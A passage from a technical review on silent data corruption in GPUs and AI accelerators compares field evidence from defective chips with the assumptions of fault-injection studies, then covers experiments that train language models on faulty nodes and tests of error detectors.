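Meta (2022) adds temperature and the path that data take through the chip to the known causes of silent data corruption, and Meta (2025) reports that silicon defects are often behind silent errors in AI hardware. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that at least ten times as many defective chips reach data centres as published industry targets allow. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, a white paper by experts from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies reports that silent corruption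 is becoming more common in data centres. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, published the white paper. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) names silent corruption among the failures that Meta's engineers had to resolve when they began training models on new hardware, AMD's MI350X GPUs.

The most detailed evidence on GPUs comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training jobs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. The overall rate was about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a job with 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate for Gemini. This is not a stable FIT rate that applies to every GPU, since 13 of the incidents occurred in the first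 half of the period and only five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the faulty devices.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter failed before deployment, another quarter within two months and 10% within six months, while 40% first failed after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

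### Which assumptions fail

The usual injected fault is a single, transient bit flip that is equally likely to occur anywhere at any time. The table compares these assumptions with the evidence from ByteDance's GPUs.

| Usual assumption | Evidence from defective GPUs | Possible bias in a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The fault occurs once | Lei and colleagues could reproduce every confirmed incident on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days | Understates the damage over a long run |
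| It corrupts one value | One faulty matrix unit produced wrong values in groups of four, at regular intervals | Understates the damage per fault |
| Every circuit is equally likely to fail | Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication, and all four still multiplied 16-bit floating-point matrices correctly | Overstates the risk for some number formats and understates it for others |
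| Every moment is equally likely | Many GPUs first failed after about a year | Understates the risk for older hardware if the fault rate comes from new chips |
| The data do not affect the fault | Some GPUs failed only for numbers in certain ranges | Could go either way |

Dependence on the data can change a failure fraction greatly. Suppose 1% of a network's calculations involve very large numbers. An error in one of these causes a failure half the time, while an error anywhere else does so 1% of the time. Uniform random injection gives a failure fraction of

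0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.5%

The correct figure is 50% for a chip that miscalculates only with very large numbers and 1% for one that miscalculates only with the other numbers.

The size of the errors also varies from chip to chip. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU whose errors stayed below 0.001 and another whose errors reached the tens of thousands. On a GPU that Lei and colleagues studied, a calculation that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Random bit flips produce a mixture of small and large errors that may not resemble the errors from any of these chips.

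Some real defects do fit the simple model. On one of ByteDance's machines, a single bit of a 32-bit number changed between when the program saved it and when it read it back. ECC did not detect the change. A campaign that leaves out memory faults because the memory has ECC would miss this case.

An average over chips can also mislead, because a few very bad chips can dominate it while most defective chips behave quite differently. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defect, the share of replays with an error ranged from 0.000001% to 100%, depending on the GPU.

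A further assumption is that changing the software leaves the fault unchanged. This is true of injected faults by design, but on real defective chips, extra instructions can alter the fault. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code, the error rate fell on two GPUs, and "not a number" (NaN) results appeared where there had been none. An injection campaign could therefore correctly measure how a safeguard handles a given set of errors but miss its effect on how often errors occur.

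*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million simulator-hours to inject faults into the gates of a data-centre GPU design and record which bits and threads were corrupted together. Faster tools can use these patterns in place of guesses, which can be unrealistic. Because the faults were simulated, a comparison with defective chips would be needed to show how common each pattern is in the field.

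### Training on machines known to be faulty

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on real faulty machines. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions and the loss measures how wrong they are. The backward pass then calculates gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and an optimizer uses them to adjust the weights.

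The machines came from a cloud provider that tests each node, a server with several AI accelerators, before customers use it and again after they return it. The tests include a short training run with known correct results. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes that had failed because of silent corruption and 15 that had passed. Some of the faulty nodes had passed at first and failed only after customers had trained models on them.

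Each faulty node trained the same model as a healthy partner, at the same time and on the same data. The compiler fixed the order of all instructions, and the researchers confirmed that all the healthy nodes gave identical results. They could therefore attribute any difference within a pair to the faulty hardware. Because early errors would affect everything after them, they ran three versions of the experiment:

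- **Operations:** they compared the results of each attention and feed-forward calculation, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones before the next calculation.
- **Optimizer steps:** they let errors spread through a whole step, compared the gradients, then copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty one.
- **Whole runs:** they corrected nothing.

For the operations, they used a model with 16 layers, half as many as Llama 3 8B, and trained it for 4,500 steps. Three faulty nodes made no errors at all. The other 12 differed enormously. For the optimizer steps, they used all 32 layers and measured the worst gradient error on each node:

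worst gradient error = largest value over all steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the healthy node's list of gradients, g′ is the faulty node's list, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. The table shows five of the nodes.

| Node | Wrong values in forward attention | Largest average error, relative to the correct value | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 318 times | 5.1% |
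| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 times | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 99 times | 3.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 times | 3.7% |
| 2 | None | None | 0.2% |

Node 11 had the worst gradient error. How often a node produced wrong values was a poor guide to its gradient error. Node 10 produced wrong values about 74 million times as often as Node 14 in the first experiment but had a much smaller gradient error than Node 14 in the second experiment.

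One reason is that the measurement affected the fault. Node 14 rarely made errors when it had to stop for a comparison after every operation, but made them at every step in the gradient experiment. Ma and colleagues suggest that the pauses prevented errors by reducing the load on the accelerators. The gradient experiment also used twice as many layers and 16 times as many training examples per step, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference.

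Errors were also uneven over time. Nodes 10 and 11 had large bursts of errors in the first few steps, while Node 7 usually made none but had occasional spikes. A campaign that spreads faults evenly over a run would not reproduce these bursts.

In the full training runs, the researchers trained the 32-layer model from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty node stayed almost identical to that on its healthy partner, but the weights drifted apart. Node 13's weights matched its partner's exactly until about step 450 and then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates despite their very different error frequencies. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. A harmless rounding difference might have the same effect, so drift alone is not evidence of a worse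 model.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model fine-tuned on the healthy node scored 90.79%. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the answers, and the errors on most faulty nodes changed no more answers than that. But the loss jumped on Nodes 4, 6 and 7. Training recovered on Nodes 4 and 7, but the jump on Node 6 came near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero. No node had such a jump on OpenbookQA, another of the tests.

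One ruined model from 15 nodes is too little data to estimate the failure fraction reliably. Even if the nodes were a random sample of defective machines, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for CosmosQA would run from about 0.2% to 32%. The set-up could also bias the result in either direction. Training each model entirely on one faulty node makes the effects more visible than in a job with thousands of healthy nodes, but 2,500 steps is a short run, and large models may be more fragile.

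### Unstable training and larger models

Three of the same researchers, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), tested some of these possibilities on 12 faulty nodes in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. At their default rate, the worst final loss was 0.17% above the healthy node's. At ten times that rate, five nodes ended with losses more than 0.5% above the healthy node's, including one on which training broke down completely.

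Errors did most of their damage during the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising. When the researchers kept the same high learning rate but started the faulty nodes from a model that a healthy node had already trained for 2,000 steps, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above normal. A simulated campaign that injects faults only into a partly trained model could therefore miss the most sensitive period.

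Model size affected whether faults occurred. Node 6 made no errors with a model whose internal vectors held 1,024 numbers, but it did with vectors of 2,048. Node 10 ran the default model without error, but a model with vectors of 6,144 numbers eventually produced NaN. Skipping the affected steps did not prevent the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. Injection into a small model cannot reveal this pattern, because the experimenter supplies the fault whether or not the hardware would have produced one.

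### Comparing with simulated faults

He, Hutton and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023). They simulated failures in the logic of an accelerator, using the design of an industrial chip to work out the resulting errors, and ran more than 2.9 million training experiments. From these they derived the conditions a fault must meet to spoil training. They then designed a check for abnormally large values in the optimizer's record of past gradients and in the variances kept by normalization layers.

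Both simulated and real hardware faults can lower accuracy or make training diverge, but only under certain conditions. The studies differ too much to compare how often this happens. He, Hutton and colleagues counted simulated faults in networks that were small compared with language models, whereas Ma and colleagues counted machines that made repeated errors while training models with billions of weights. Ma and colleagues point out the differences in model size and workload.

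Newer simulations are closer to the field experiments. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected intermittent faults into Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. They saw NaN values, short jumps in the loss and lasting drift in the weights, all of which also occurred on the faulty nodes. To recover, they detect suspicious updates and recompute the latest step. This works if the fault is gone by then, but some of ByteDance's GPUs made an error in every replay, so the repeated step would need to run on different hardware.

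Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the effect of a forward-pass fault depends on its location. Faults in the part of attention that compares tokens caused lasting deviations. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, all nine nodes with forward-pass errors made them more often in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Together, the results suggest that attention deserves particular protection, but this conclusion is tentative because Xia and colleagues measured the harm done by injected errors, whereas Ma and colleagues measured how often real errors occurred, and only in the output of attention as a whole.

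Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison by testing the same detectors on defective GPUs and on injected faults. They injected the faults by changing the inputs or outputs of calculations during training. Their own system, SDCHunter, replays suspicious work on two groups of GPUs and compares the results.

| Detector | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or the size of the gradients | 25% | 16% for loss, 17% for gradients |
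| The check by He, Hutton and colleagues | 50% | 33% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% |
| Comparing all intermediate values | 100% | 100% |

The detectors rank in nearly the same order in both columns, which supports using injection to compare them. The injected faults were harder to find, perhaps because a defective GPU makes repeated errors and gives the detector more chances to find it. But SDCHunter's perfect score on real defects is weak evidence. All the real-world percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 40, and SDCHunter itself had found 40 defective GPUs. If those GPUs formed the test set, it could not have missed any.

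### What the field data lack

Engineers rarely know exactly where the defect in a defective chip is. Lei and colleagues traced one case to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit by mapping the positions of the wrong values. In most cases, the published evidence identifies only a type of calculation or a number format. That is not enough to inject an equivalent fault into a simulated chip and check whether the simulation predicts the same errors.

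Results are difficult to reproduce even with the faulty device at hand. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one defective GPU with identical settings, and the loss went wrong in only one run. Another GPU passed every offline test after a restart, but the fault came back a month later.

The known defective chips are also a biased sample, because each one first had to fail a test or cause a suspicious result. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines that had produced errors in training, the diagnostics caught only two. All eight had passed screening before entering service, so the low detection rate partly reflects this selection. Nobody therefore knows how many defective chips remain undetected, or whether their errors resemble the known ones.

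Outside researchers can rarely check the results, because cloud providers and AI companies own the machines. Even Ma and colleagues had only temporary access to their faulty nodes. The provider then began repairing them and returning them to service, which removes the defects another group would need to repeat the study.
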